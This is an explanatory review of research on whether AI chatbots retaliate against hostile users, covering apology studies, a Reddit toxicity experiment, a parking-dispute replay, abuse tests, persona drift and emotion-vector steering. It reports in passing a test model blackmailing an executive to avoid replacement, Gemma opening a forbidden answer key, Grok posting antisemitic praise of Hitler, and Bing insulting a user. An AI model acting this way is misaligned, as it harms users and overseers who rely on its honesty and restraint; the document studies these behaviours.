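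Zeng and colleagues suggest that the apologetic models were better trained, so they attracted calmer users and frustrated them less. But their data give little support to the idea that these models attracted calmer users, because how often a model apologized was almost unrelated to how hostile users' first messages were (a correlation of 0.05).

In an experiment reported in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), raising a chatbot's competence from the lowest level to the highest reduced users' frustration by 2.16 points, while raising its warmth from lowest to highest reduced frustration by 0.74 points. Frustration isn't hostility, but this suggests that users care more about getting a good answer than about being treated warmly. If so, today's much more capable models may give people less reason to be abusive than the models of 2023 did.

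#### Does the apology cause the hostility?

Researchers suspect that people sometimes do grow more hostile. A model trained on people's preferences may learn to apologize instead of solving the problem. Of the 53 genuine apologies in one sample, 57% came with a refusal or no real answer. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that a rote apology for a serious harm may even be insulting. Someone might also lose their temper when a chatbot says "I apologize for the confusion" for the third time and then repeats the same wrong answer.

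But the wrong answer could have made them just as angry without the apology. Models also tend to apologize because the user has complained, as *Chatbot apologies* points out, so the user's annoyance may have caused the apology. Controlling for earlier hostility doesn't solve this, because the detectors find no hostility in a message such as "no, that's still wrong". Such messages are common in some settings. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that programmers corrected the AI, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts to coding agents.

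The ratio of 1.25 could therefore be too high. It could also be too low, because an earlier apology may have caused the earlier hostility, and adjusting for that hostility would then remove part of the effect being measured. Zeng and colleagues make no causal claim and say an experiment would be needed. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) tested rote, explanatory and empathic apologies, but it measured which ones users preferred, not how they behaved afterwards.

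Another hint that softening language works differently for chatbots comes from Mitiaeva and Xiao, who compared 15,881 ChatGPT conversations with 10,784 conversations between people. When a person used more hedges, apologies, thanks and similar phrases, the other person's next message tended to resemble theirs more closely in wording and sentiment, but when ChatGPT used more of them, the user's next message tended to resemble its message less. Again, this may be because the chatbot softens its language when it has failed. The user's message can also differ from the chatbot's without being unfriendly.

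### When chatbots talk to people who post toxic comments

The people in these logs came to the chatbot on their own, whereas Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, invited people who had recently been hostile to someone else. With the agreement of seven Reddit communities, they contacted users who had just had a comment with a high toxicity score removed. Of 7,393 people invited, 893 agreed to take part, without pay. The researchers randomly assigned 340 of them to a control group that had no conversation and the other 553 to chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which tried to get them to think about how they behaved online.

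The first wave ran from August to December 2023. The invitation mentioned the removed comment, and the chatbot began by quoting it and asking, "Why do you think you wrote that?" Many people got defensive or found the chatbot condescending. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?"

For the second wave, which ran until April 2024, the researchers made the chatbot more casual and had it avoid discussing the removed comment. It opened by asking what makes online conversations productive, or about something the person had done online that they weren't proud of. Among people who answered the opening question, the share of conversations that included some hostility fell from 29% in the first wave to 11% in the second, and the share in which people reflected on their own behaviour rose from 12% to 34%.

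The two waves aren't comparable, so the gentler approach may not explain the difference between them. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to a wave, and they changed the invitation along with the chatbot. About 20% of those invited agreed to take part in the first wave and 9% in the second. The blunt invitation may have attracted people who wanted to argue about their removed comment.

That could account for the whole difference. Suppose everyone who would accept the vague invitation would also accept the blunt one, and that 11% of these people would be hostile in either wave. The blunt invitation also brings in others, who make up more than half of the first wave. If 45% of those extra people were hostile, the first wave's overall rate would be 29%, even if the chatbot's manner made no difference. This is plausible because people with a more toxic record on Reddit were also more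 likely to be hostile to the chatbot. Being confronted with a removed comment probably also annoyed some people, so both explanations may well be partly right.

The chatbots in the study never answered in anger. Sometimes a hostile person became less hostile after a calm reply, and in many other cases the person gave up and left. Without angry chatbots for comparison, the study can't show whether calmness helped. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) examines how models respond to users who keep abusing them.

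*Taming toxic talk* also can't show whether people grew more hostile as they talked. The researchers labeled each conversation as a whole, and half had three or fewer messages from each side.

In the four weeks after their comment was removed, people who had talked to a chatbot were no less toxic on Reddit than the control group, by any of the study's measures. Having a hostile conversation with the chatbot didn't predict an increase in toxicity either. So there is no sign that arguing with a chatbot made people nastier to others in any lasting way, though a four-week average would miss a bad mood that lasted an hour.

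## Do language models answer hostility with hostility?

Language models write insults and threats when someone asks them to predict what an angry person will say next. There is much less evidence that they insult people who insult them. When a model replies as itself to an abusive user, it usually objects, apologizes, stops working on the task or leaves the conversation, though some tests have not looked for insults.

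### ChatGPT in the car park

The claim that models retaliate comes mainly from *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (2026), by the linguists Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper. They had ChatGPT 4.0 write its own version of the turns in the five filmed parking arguments where people had matched each other's rudeness. For each turn, they gave ChatGPT the human dialogue so far, described the setting and the speakers, and asked for "the most plausible response" by a particular person. Then they asked it to explain its choice.

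They scored the real turns and ChatGPT's turns with the points system described earlier, which counts insults and adjusts for length. The adjustment is the number of standard deviations by which a turn is longer or shorter than average. For example, "you fucking idiot" gets 2 points for being a conventional insult, 2 for containing two insulting words and 1 for being aimed at "you", for a total of 5. The paper's worked examples imply that the average turn has about eight words, with a standard deviation of about six, so this three-word turn loses about 0.9 points and its final score is about 4.1.

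| | People | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average impoliteness score | 1.57 | 1.04 |
| Insulting or negative words per turn | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Turns with implied impoliteness | 9% | 27% |

ChatGPT was less impolite than the people overall, by 0.53 points (95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, 0.08 to 0.97). But it more often used implied impoliteness, rudeness conveyed through sarcasm or innuendo instead of insulting words. When one man threatened another, the real victim swore at him. ChatGPT's version of the reply was, "Wow. Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?"

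ChatGPT's turns also became more impolite as the disputes went on, by about 0.08 points a turn (95% interval 0.01 to 0.14). The paper's main text misprints the lower end of the interval as 0.1, which is higher than the estimate itself. Some of ChatGPT's lines were openly abusive, including "I swear I'll key your fucking car".

Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that a hostile conversation can gradually override the training that keeps a model polite. Lancaster University put this more strongly in its press release, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, saying that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". OpenAI replied that the study used GPT-4o, which is no longer available, and that the company had since made its models more reliable in long conversations (Desmarais, 2026, *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*).

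Sarcasm alone adds nothing to the score, so the score probably understates how rude ChatGPT was. The omission matters because Culpeper's earlier research suggested that people may find unconventional rudeness more offensive than ordinary insults.

Longer turns score higher even when they are polite. A courteous turn of 24 words would score about 2.6, slightly more than the 2.5 that the paper gives to "Get out of taking fucking pictures". A rise of 0.08 points a turn comes to about one point over 12 turns, and ChatGPT could have produced that rise just by writing six more words. Its later insults suggest that the wording changed too, but the paper doesn't estimate that change separately from length.

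### Guessing what an angry person would say

ChatGPT was answering for a speaker in these disputes, and nobody insulted ChatGPT itself. Its explanations described the speaker in the third person, as a commentator would. In one, it wrote that the speaker "mocks A with sarcasm", and in another it discussed whether the speaker should escalate or justify himself. It sometimes also asked the researchers to confirm that the abusive material was for an academic project and wouldn't cause harm in real life.

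A model that predicts hostile words from an angry man in a car park isn't necessarily hostile itself, just as a novelist can write a convincing threat without wanting to hurt anyone. A gracious apology would have been a poor prediction. Most of ChatGPT's guesses were milder than what the people really said.

Some of ChatGPT's guesses were too rude. In one dispute, a woman who had stayed out of the argument said, "Excuse me," and then, "Could you move please?" ChatGPT guessed she would say, "Jesus, get a grip — it's a parking space, not a war zone." Tantucci and Culpeper find such cases especially worrying. But the rude reply can't be retaliation, even by the character, because she hadn't been arguing with anyone. ChatGPT wrongly guessed that someone joining a vicious argument would be rude.

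What a model writes for a character still matters, because users of role-playing apps read the character's insults, and a character that gets nastier as the user does could make a quarrel worse. The parking study is reasonable evidence about such products, but much weaker evidence about how an assistant will treat a customer who swears at it.

A toxic reply in a chat log isn't always a hostile reaction, because users often ask for toxic text. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that users were the main source of toxicity, partly because of such requests. It also found some toxic replies that nobody had asked for, which are more relevant here.

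### What a fixed script can't show

The parking study was a replay test, in which a model answers each turn of a fixed transcript and its answers don't change what comes next. In a live test, the other party reacts to what the model says. Replay tests are useful because every model faces the same provocation, but they make escalation hard to study.

The people in the videos became ruder over time, so ChatGPT's replies may have become ruder only because the turns it was answering did. The statistical model includes the turn number but not the rudeness of the human turn ChatGPT was answering. If each human turn is 0.16 points ruder than the last, and the rudeness of ChatGPT's replies rises by half as much, ChatGPT's score will rise by 0.08 a turn, even if each reply depends only on the latest human turn.

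The parking study doesn't test whether the earlier abuse made ChatGPT ruder, because it doesn't compare ChatGPT's replies to the same line after a hostile conversation and after a calm one. ChatGPT may well be ruder after the hostile one.

The paper also presents four of ChatGPT's lines as a spiral, in which one man calls the other a "speccy little gobshite" and the other threatens to key his car. But according to the paper's description of the method, ChatGPT wrote each line in answer to the human transcript. The threat was therefore a response to what the real man had said, not to ChatGPT's insult.

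The study also can't show whether ChatGPT's sarcasm would have calmed anyone down, as the paper suggests, because nobody in the car park heard it.

Tantucci and Culpeper also argue that ChatGPT matched the impoliteness of the turns it answered, much as people do. Their evidence is that ChatGPT and people differed by only 0.10 on a measure of reciprocity, with a 95% interval from −0.44 to 0.65. But an interval that wide means there is too little data to tell whether they differed. It includes 0.53, the size of the gap in average impoliteness that the paper treats as real. A better test would check whether ChatGPT's reply gets one point ruder when the turn it answers is one point ruder.

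### When the model speaks for itself

Chatbots have themselves been hostile to users. In February 2023, an early tester of Microsoft's Bing chatbot asked where a new film was showing. The chatbot insisted that it was still 2022, called the tester rude and demanded an apology. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could provoke replies it hadn't intended, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns.

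Mirroring can't easily explain the quarrel about the date, since the user had mostly just corrected a mistake. Older chatbots could also be offensive unprovoked. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) sorted exchanges with two of them by whether the message and the reply were toxic, and focused especially on toxic replies to harmless messages.

Later evidence suggests that models respond to rudeness less warmly, but not abusively. Quan and Chen (2025) gave ChatGPT 200 questions written at four levels of politeness. It tended to give shorter and less positive answers to the ruder ones. Quan and Chen suggest that ChatGPT mirrors how people respond to impoliteness. That's plausible, but a blunt question may just call for a brief answer, or ChatGPT may be matching the style of the question.

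A less friendly answer can be just as good. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models are sensitive to the user's politeness, but that tone has no stable relationship with how well they perform a task.

#### Five messages of growing abuse

*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* tested eight models in July 2026, each speaking as itself. The user first asked for harmless help with code, facts, planning or writing, in English or Chinese. The user's next four messages escalated from frustration to insults, then personal abuse, then sustained abuse. Each model had 48 of these conversations. Three other language models labeled every reply, and the majority label counted. The table gives the results for the fifth and most abusive message.

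| Model | Ended the conversation | Stepped back | Offered further help | Did some of the work | Addressed the user's tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 65% | 100% | 17% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88% | 100% | 15% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 83% | 79% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 23% | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 25% | 31% | 13% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29% | 100% | 92% | 75% |
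| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 25% | 52% | 23% | 15% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 35% | 50% | 33% | 38% |

A model counted as ending the conversation only if it said it wouldn't continue and gave no way to resume. Milder responses, such as pausing until the user was ready, counted as stepping back. Human coders agreed fairly well with the labels for ending a conversation, but less well with those for stepping back.

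None of these categories is hostility. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended half of its conversations, typically with a line like "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." It never addressed the user's tone. Grok 4.5 usually objected to the abuse and continued the task.

However, the judges weren't asked to label insults, so the study doesn't measure how often models retaliated. A reply that fixed the user's code and called the user a fool could count as doing the work. Such replies probably weren't common, since the paper doesn't mention them, but that's weaker evidence than a count.

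The two Claude models always offered further help but rarely did any work in their last reply. They might already have finished the job by the fifth message, so this isn't clear evidence that they were withholding effort in response to hostility. The judges couldn't check, because they saw only one message and one reply at a time.

No model ended a conversation in its first three replies. Models ended 4 of 384 conversations at the fourth message and 62 at the fifth. This test has the same problem as the parking study, because the messages got worse as the conversation got longer. The researchers also tested a user who stayed frustrated but made no personal attacks. On the tasks used in both versions, models ended 1 of 64 conversations with the frustrated user and 11 of 96 with the abusive one. This suggests that the abuse mattered, although the two scripts differed in other ways too.

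The script continued even after a model said it was ending the conversation. Models ended four conversations at the fourth message. In three of these, the model didn't end the conversation again at the fifth message, though the user was at least as abusive, so its earlier exit wasn't a firm decision to stop engaging with the user.

#### Distress without retaliation

A model can also get more emotional when the user's tone stays the same. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models impossible number puzzles and kept telling them they were wrong. In the longest version, the user rejected seven answers in a row with neutral messages such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Another model rated each reply from 0 (no sign of frustration) to 10 (complete breakdown).

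The average score of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 on its first reply to 5.5 on its eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached at least 5, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. The user never became angrier, so growing hostility from the user can't explain Gemma's rise, though it might explain ChatGPT's in the parking disputes.

But Gemma mostly criticized itself. It apologized, called its performance abysmal and sometimes lapsed into nonsense. Soligo and colleagues also had another model provoke Gemma in open-ended conversations, using tactics such as dismissal and threats. Of the models in that test, Gemma expressed the most fear, depression and frustration, but not the most anger.

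Occasionally, a model's response seemed closer to defiance. Gemini Flash told one user that it would no longer respond to messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect". Soligo and colleagues also cite a Google report in which Gemini 3 Pro used an emoticon of someone flipping a table when it was frustrated. Neither response is an insult, but a refusal to cooperate could cause more trouble than one if the model were doing important work.

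#### Leaving an abusive conversation

Some models can end a conversation rather than only say they are leaving. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) announced in August that the two models could do this in the company's consumer apps. The company was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but wanted an easy precaution in case its welfare matters. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown what Anthropic called "apparent distress" with users seeking harmful content, and it tended to end harmful conversations when it could. It mostly did so when users persisted with harmful requests or abuse after it had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect them.

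Claude may end a chat only after attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a chat when someone might be at imminent risk of hurting themselves or others. After a chat ends, the user can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

Ending a conversation would be a poor way to take revenge, because it does the user almost no harm, but it does limit how long a quarrel can go on. The newer Claude models in the abuse study never wrote that they were leaving for good. However, the researchers used them through a programming interface, not the consumer apps for which Anthropic had announced the ability to end conversations.

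#### Users who react

In a live test, a model's first sharp reply might make the user angrier, and the user's next message might then draw an even sharper reply. The abuse study couldn't detect this because its user sent the same five messages whatever the model said.

The Reddit experiment by Foote and colleagues, in which the chatbots stayed calm with hostile users, is the best live evidence with real people. But the researchers had prepared the chatbots beforehand by posing as difficult users, reading the transcripts and adjusting the chatbots' instructions. The result shows that developers could already make a chatbot stay calm in 2023 and 2024, but not that a chatbot would do so without such instructions.

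It's cheaper to have a language model play the user. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a simulated customer has instructions about both its problem and its emotions, including what to do if the customer service agent ignores its emotional needs. But simulated customers may be too nice. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that they put up with the agent's mistakes and never expressed real frustration. Agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. If that's typical, a model that stays polite to a simulated customer could still be rude to a real one.

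### Can a model be both humanlike and restrained?

Developers train models to imitate people, who answer rudeness with rudeness, but also to be polite. Tantucci and Culpeper argue that a model can't fully do both in a hostile conversation. They think this conflict is close to unavoidable and argue that no set of moral rules will remove it, because imitation is fundamental to these systems.

The argument wrongly equates being humanlike with retaliating. Many people respond to an insult by ignoring it, making a joke or walking away. The woman's "Could you move please?" was as human a response as the men's threats. Culpeper and Tantucci's own principle of reciprocity allows for people who deliberately rise above an insult. A developer who wants a restrained model can therefore train it to favour these human responses over retaliation.

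Results from Soligo and colleagues suggest that this works, at least for distress. Before they were trained to be assistants, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of negative emotion when continuing the same texts. The assistant training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. All three had learned from human writing, so learning to imitate people didn't determine how they would behave under pressure.

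The researchers then trained Gemma further on 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles, teaching it to prefer the calm answer in each pair to the frustrated one. The share of its replies that scored at least 5 for frustration fell from 35% to 0.3%, including on questions unlike the puzzles. Its score on a test of emotional understanding didn't fall. These results are a reason to doubt that a model must become less humanlike to become calmer, though retaliation may be harder to train away than despair.

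Tantucci and Culpeper are more persuasive when they argue that what counts as rude differs between cultures and situations. A reply that seems firm to one user may seem contemptuous to another, so no single rule about politeness will suit every conversation. That makes it hard to decide how blunt a model should be with an abusive user, but the model clearly shouldn't threaten to damage the user's car.

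## What could carry hostility from turn to turn in a model?

The text of the conversation is the most likely carrier, because an insult can affect a later turn only if the insult, or some trace of it, is still in the context window. The model's internal activity matters too, but the model computes that activity from the text, so the possible routes overlap. For example, an instruction to match the user's tone changes how a model responds to hostile text, and a memory feature can bring old text back into the context window.

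Few experiments have tested hostility itself. Most measured distress, rule-breaking or harmful advice, so their results suggest what could carry hostility from turn to turn but are weaker evidence of what actually carries it.

### Continuing the tone of the conversation

Insults tend to follow insults in the human writing that models learn to continue. A model that has learned this pattern will write more insults after reading one, whatever caused the pattern.

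In the invented calm and heated threads, no commenter influenced another. A model that had learned to predict those threads would still write hostile comments more often after a hostile comment than after a civil one, because a hostile comment is a sign of a heated thread. If a moderator deleted the first insult, the model would write fewer insults afterwards. Hostility would therefore spread from turn to turn in the model's writing, even though it never spread among the commenters.

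The model's own words have the same effect, because they become part of the text it continues. Soligo and colleagues tested this with distress. They took some of Gemma's most frustrated replies, removed the last 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), paraphrased the rest and had several models finish them. No model consistently recovered. The extra training described earlier had almost eliminated Gemma's highly frustrated replies, but it had not taught the model to recover once frustration was already in the text. When the retrained Gemma finished these texts, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

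Those models were finishing a single reply, though, and a new message from the user may break the pattern. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers and compared these conversations with similar ones that had no rejections. After four rejections of its answers to ordinary requests, Gemma averaged 4.6 out of 10 for frustration, compared with 0.3 in the other conversations. When the user then sent a neutral message, Gemma's frustration score fell to almost nothing, even though the rejections and its own despairing replies were still in the context window.

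Gemma's questionnaire answers still showed more negative emotion after the neutral message. That could be a sign of a lingering state, but the whole conversation was still in Gemma's context, and it may have based its answers on what it had written. The rejections also didn't make Gemma worse at a separate task, correcting arithmetic mistakes. Gemma is only one model, and its frustration was mostly with itself, so an angry tone might last longer.

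Chat logs are less useful here. Yan and colleagues found a correlation between toxic user messages and toxic replies, but it is based on averages over whole conversations, which discard the order of the messages.

This mechanism resembles norm inference more than the other human mechanisms, since both use earlier messages as evidence. But the model may only be predicting what usually comes next, whereas a person infers what the group will accept. Unlike payback, it doesn't require anyone to have attacked the model, which is why ChatGPT could write insults for strangers arguing in a car park.

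### Instructions to match the user's tone

Companies usually give a chatbot a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. If one instruction is to sound like the user, the model may reply to a hostile user with hostility because it is following that instruction.

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, gave this as part of its explanation for a notorious failure. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X, and called itself "MechaHitler". That evening, its replies stopped. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI later apologized and blamed an update that had gone live at about 11 p.m. on 7 July and stayed in place for 16 hours. The update had unexpectedly brought back some old instructions.

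xAI blamed three lines in particular. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reply like a human and be engaging. The remaining line, which Willison (2025) quotes in full, told Grok to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response. xAI said the instructions had made Grok reinforce views that users had already expressed, including hate speech in the same thread. The line about tone had led it to follow earlier posts when it should have responded responsibly or refused.

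If xAI is right, hostility spread from users' posts to Grok's. Payback doesn't explain this, because Grok joined in with hateful posts instead of attacking the people who wrote them. The process was closer to norm inference, except that Grok had instructions to follow a group's norms, while people have to work those norms out for themselves.

But a company's account of its own failure is weak evidence about the cause. A few lines of outdated text are easy to delete, and blaming them is less embarrassing than blaming the model's training or a deliberate decision about its character. xAI said it found the lines through ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. The method is good, but neither Engadget nor Willison quotes any results, so outsiders can't tell whether the line about tone would have caused the posts by itself or only in combination with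 the others. Grok's later behaviour doesn't show which, because xAI reworked the rest of the system when it removed the old instructions.

Matching users' tone also can't explain everything Grok did, because some of its Nazi references were unprompted. On 9 July, xAI's owner, Elon Musk, said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That is a different problem, since a chatbot could agree to praise Hitler in a polite tone. Musk had also promoted another update to Grok a few days earlier, so the old instructions may not have been the only recent change. The line about tone probably contributed, but a model with strong training against hate speech should have been able to follow it without praising Hitler.

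### Drifting away from the assistant's character

An assistant's politeness is part of the character it acquires in training. In persona drift, a model gradually departs from that character over a long conversation, and it could become ruder as it does.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure drift inside three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had each model play 275 characters, such as a pirate, a ghost and a consultant. Each character answered 240 questions under five different sets of instructions, which made 1,200 replies. The researchers averaged the activations over the replies in which the model played the part, then did the same for replies in which it spoke as itself. The axis is the difference between the two:

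axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations across the characters

To find where a reply falls on the axis, researchers multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the axis and add up the results. A high total means the activations look like those the model produces when it acts as an assistant, and a low total means they look more like those it produces in role play.

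Lu and colleagues used steering to test whether the axis affects behaviour. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it writes. When they pushed the models away from the assistant end, the models more readily claimed to be someone else. When they pushed the models toward it, the models gave fewer harmful answers to prompts that asked them to play harmful characters.

They then tracked the models over conversations of up to 15 turns in which another model played the user. The models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The messages that moved them away included emotional confessions, demands to describe what it is like to be an AI, and complaints that the model was still hedging.

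None of the four kinds of conversation involved a hostile user, so the study doesn't show whether insults push a model along the axis. The models that drifted became, if anything, too supportive rather than insulting. Qwen encouraged one user's belief in a new theory of AI sentience and promised to be with another user forever as that user was cutting off all other contact.

Drift toward hostility is still possible. When the researchers mapped personality traits in a similar way, "calm" was at the assistant's end and "bitter" was at the other. But distance from the assistant isn't enough to predict how a model will behave. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

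#### Does the drift last?

The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position. If so, one ordinary request could reverse a model's drift, and drift would be unlikely to sustain hostility from turn to turn.

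The analysis doesn't quite establish this, because it didn't include the model's previous position as a predictor. A message from a therapy conversation also indicates roughly what the earlier messages were about, so some of its predictive power may come from those earlier messages.

One of their case studies supports this more directly. After a user told Qwen to play a broker of illegal financial information, Qwen moved away from the assistant end and gave unethical advice. The user then asked ordinary questions that called for explanations, and Qwen moved back. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns.

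*Persona drift* can also mean that a model gradually stops playing the character its system prompt describes. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research that found substantial drift of this kind within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed cause is attention decay, in which the instructions at the start lose influence as the conversation grows. That can't explain the drift in *The Assistant Axis*, because those models had no system prompt. Attention decay could even make a chatbot more polite, since a model told to play a rude character may go back to being a courteous assistant.

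*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) connects persona drift with the patterns that models settle into when they talk to each other. Persona drift is probably most like a person's mood, since a model that had drifted would also treat a new topic differently. Unlike a mood, drift doesn't fade with time, and only new text can reverse it.

### Internal representations of emotion

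In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of activity in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. They had Claude write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The resulting emotion vectors also become active in other text. For instance, the "terrified" vector was more active when a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol than 1,000 mg.

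Sofroniew and colleagues test how vectors such as "angry" affect Claude's behaviour. They leave open whether Claude feels anything, and an active "angry" vector doesn't show that it feels angry.

#### What changed when researchers altered the vectors

Claude's replies became harsher when the researchers added the "angry", "desperate" or "afraid" vector, or subtracted the "happy", "loving" or "calm" one. In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted the future. Claude normally disagreed politely. When the researchers subtracted a large amount of "calm", it swore, told the user they were having a mental breakdown and ordered them to see a psychiatrist.

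The vectors affected actions as well as tone. In one test, Claude played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and could blackmail the executive responsible. An early version of the model did so 22% of the time. Adding some of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and adding the same amount of the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. With a large amount of the "angry" vector, the model told the whole company about the executive's affair, so it could no longer use the affair to blackmail him.

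Steering shows what an active vector can do, but an insult may not activate it. When users expressed dissatisfaction with Claude, it typically replied calmly, and its "angry" vector stayed inactive. Instead, a vector became active that the researchers had derived from dialogues in which a character has reason to be angry but doesn't show it. They interpret it as a sign that the situation implies anger the speaker doesn't express, not that the speaker is secretly angry. The "angry" vector did become active when someone asked Claude to help exploit children or people with gambling problems. In that respect, Claude resembled the witnesses in the workplace experiment who punished rudeness to someone else.

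Claude also represents the other speaker's emotions separately from its own. When the researchers added the vector for an angry *other* speaker, Claude apologized, even though the user had only said hello. That vector most resembled Claude's own vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", the opposite of what retaliation would require. An apology may not end the quarrel, though, since Zeng and colleagues found that users were more often hostile after one.

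The vector for a nervous other speaker was most similar to the vectors for "impatient" and "grumpy", and Sofroniew and colleagues point out that this could make a nervous person worse. But when they added the nervous-speaker vector, Claude told the user not to worry and offered to help, so similar vectors don't necessarily lead to similar behaviour.

#### Is there anything like a mood?

The emotion vectors mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a pattern that stayed active throughout a character's turns and didn't find a convincing one, though their methods could have missed it. Claude can still use earlier text whenever it becomes relevant, so it could react to an old insult without anything like anger staying active in between.

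A person who leaves an argument angry has usually calmed down by the next day, but a model does nothing between messages. If the user returns after a week, the model reads the same text and is as likely to react to the insult as it was before.

#### Rejection and retaliation in other models

Without steering, Gemma still misbehaved more after rejection. Jhaveri and colleagues gave it chances to break rules, such as opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. It did so 65% of the time after seven rejections and 49% of the time after seven neutral replies. Almost all the increase came from opening the answer key.

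When the activity of Gemma's frustration or desperation vector was one standard deviation higher, the odds of misbehaviour were about 1.3 times as high. But adding the desperation vector reduced misbehaviour by four percentage points, about the same as adding a random vector. The researchers added only small amounts, so this is weak evidence that desperation played no part. Still, a simpler explanation is that Gemma opened the answer key because it had no other approaches left to try after failing seven times, as it wrote beforehand.

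Jhaveri and colleagues describe a study that comes closer to retaliation (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026). In 25 models, the study found a "pain" direction that responded to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. Steering along this direction raised the share of choices that harmed the user from at most 4% to between 25% and 75%, even when the model gained nothing from harming the user. Without steering, conversations that made the direction more active never led to the harmful choice, so ordinary mistreatment didn't activate it strongly enough to cause that choice.

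According to Lu and colleagues, *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used descriptions of character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily, to find directions that researchers can monitor and steer. Researchers can also use these directions to detect when further training has changed a model's character. Such a change would affect every later conversation, whether or not anyone had been rude in it.

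### Memory across conversations

Suppose that on Monday Ben swears at an assistant with a memory feature, and the software saves a note that he gets angry easily. On Thursday, he politely asks for a soup recipe, and the software puts the note into the context window along with his request. Because of the note, the assistant might be curt with him or extra careful.

If the software keeps each user's memories separate, this is more like a grudge than a mood, even though it carries over between unrelated conversations. Unlike a mood, the note doesn't fade, so it could have the same effect after a year as after a day, and Ben's outburst can't make the assistant ruder to anyone else. But an assistant that kept one set of notes for a whole office could treat Ben's colleagues differently too, depending on what the notes said.

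There seems to be no published experiment on whether this happens. Gemma recovered quickly after a neutral message, even with the full record of rejections still in the conversation, which suggests that the effect may be small. But a note could matter more than a transcript, because a single line describing a user as abusive could affect how the model interprets everything that follows, and the software might include that line in every conversation.

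### What works against hostility?

Training for politeness is the main force against all of these routes. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after its assistant training. The training made the "spiteful" and "obstinate" vectors less active just before Claude replied, along with cheerful ones such as "playful" and "enthusiastic". It made "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active. The changes were much the same for neutral and difficult prompts, so Claude seems to have become more subdued in general rather than only with difficult users. Gemma's assistant training, by contrast, made it more prone to frustration.

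Jhaveri and colleagues separated the effect of training from the effect of the text by training five new versions of Gemma and giving each one the same conversations as the original, with the same seven rejections and despairing replies. The new versions broke the rules 12 to 39 percentage points less often than the original, so a hostile or despairing history doesn't determine what a model does next.

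Most of that improvement had nothing to do with rejection, because the new versions also behaved better after neutral conversations. Only two of them clearly reduced the *extra* rule-breaking that rejection caused, and both became worse at correcting errors. In Claude, subtracting "loving" or "calm" made the model harsher, but adding them made it more sycophantic. When "loving" was added, it told the user with the prophetic paintings that they had a profound gift. A developer could probably remove hostility by making a model agree with everyone, but users would be worse off.

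Developers can also intervene while a model is writing. Lu and colleagues used a method called activation capping, which stops the model from moving too far from the assistant end of the axis:

new h = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations, v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the model's position on the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 8 and the model is at 5, the formula adds 3 units of v, which raises the position to 8. If the model is above 8, nothing changes. Capping cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without making the models less capable. The researchers didn't test whether capping keeps a model polite to someone who insults it.

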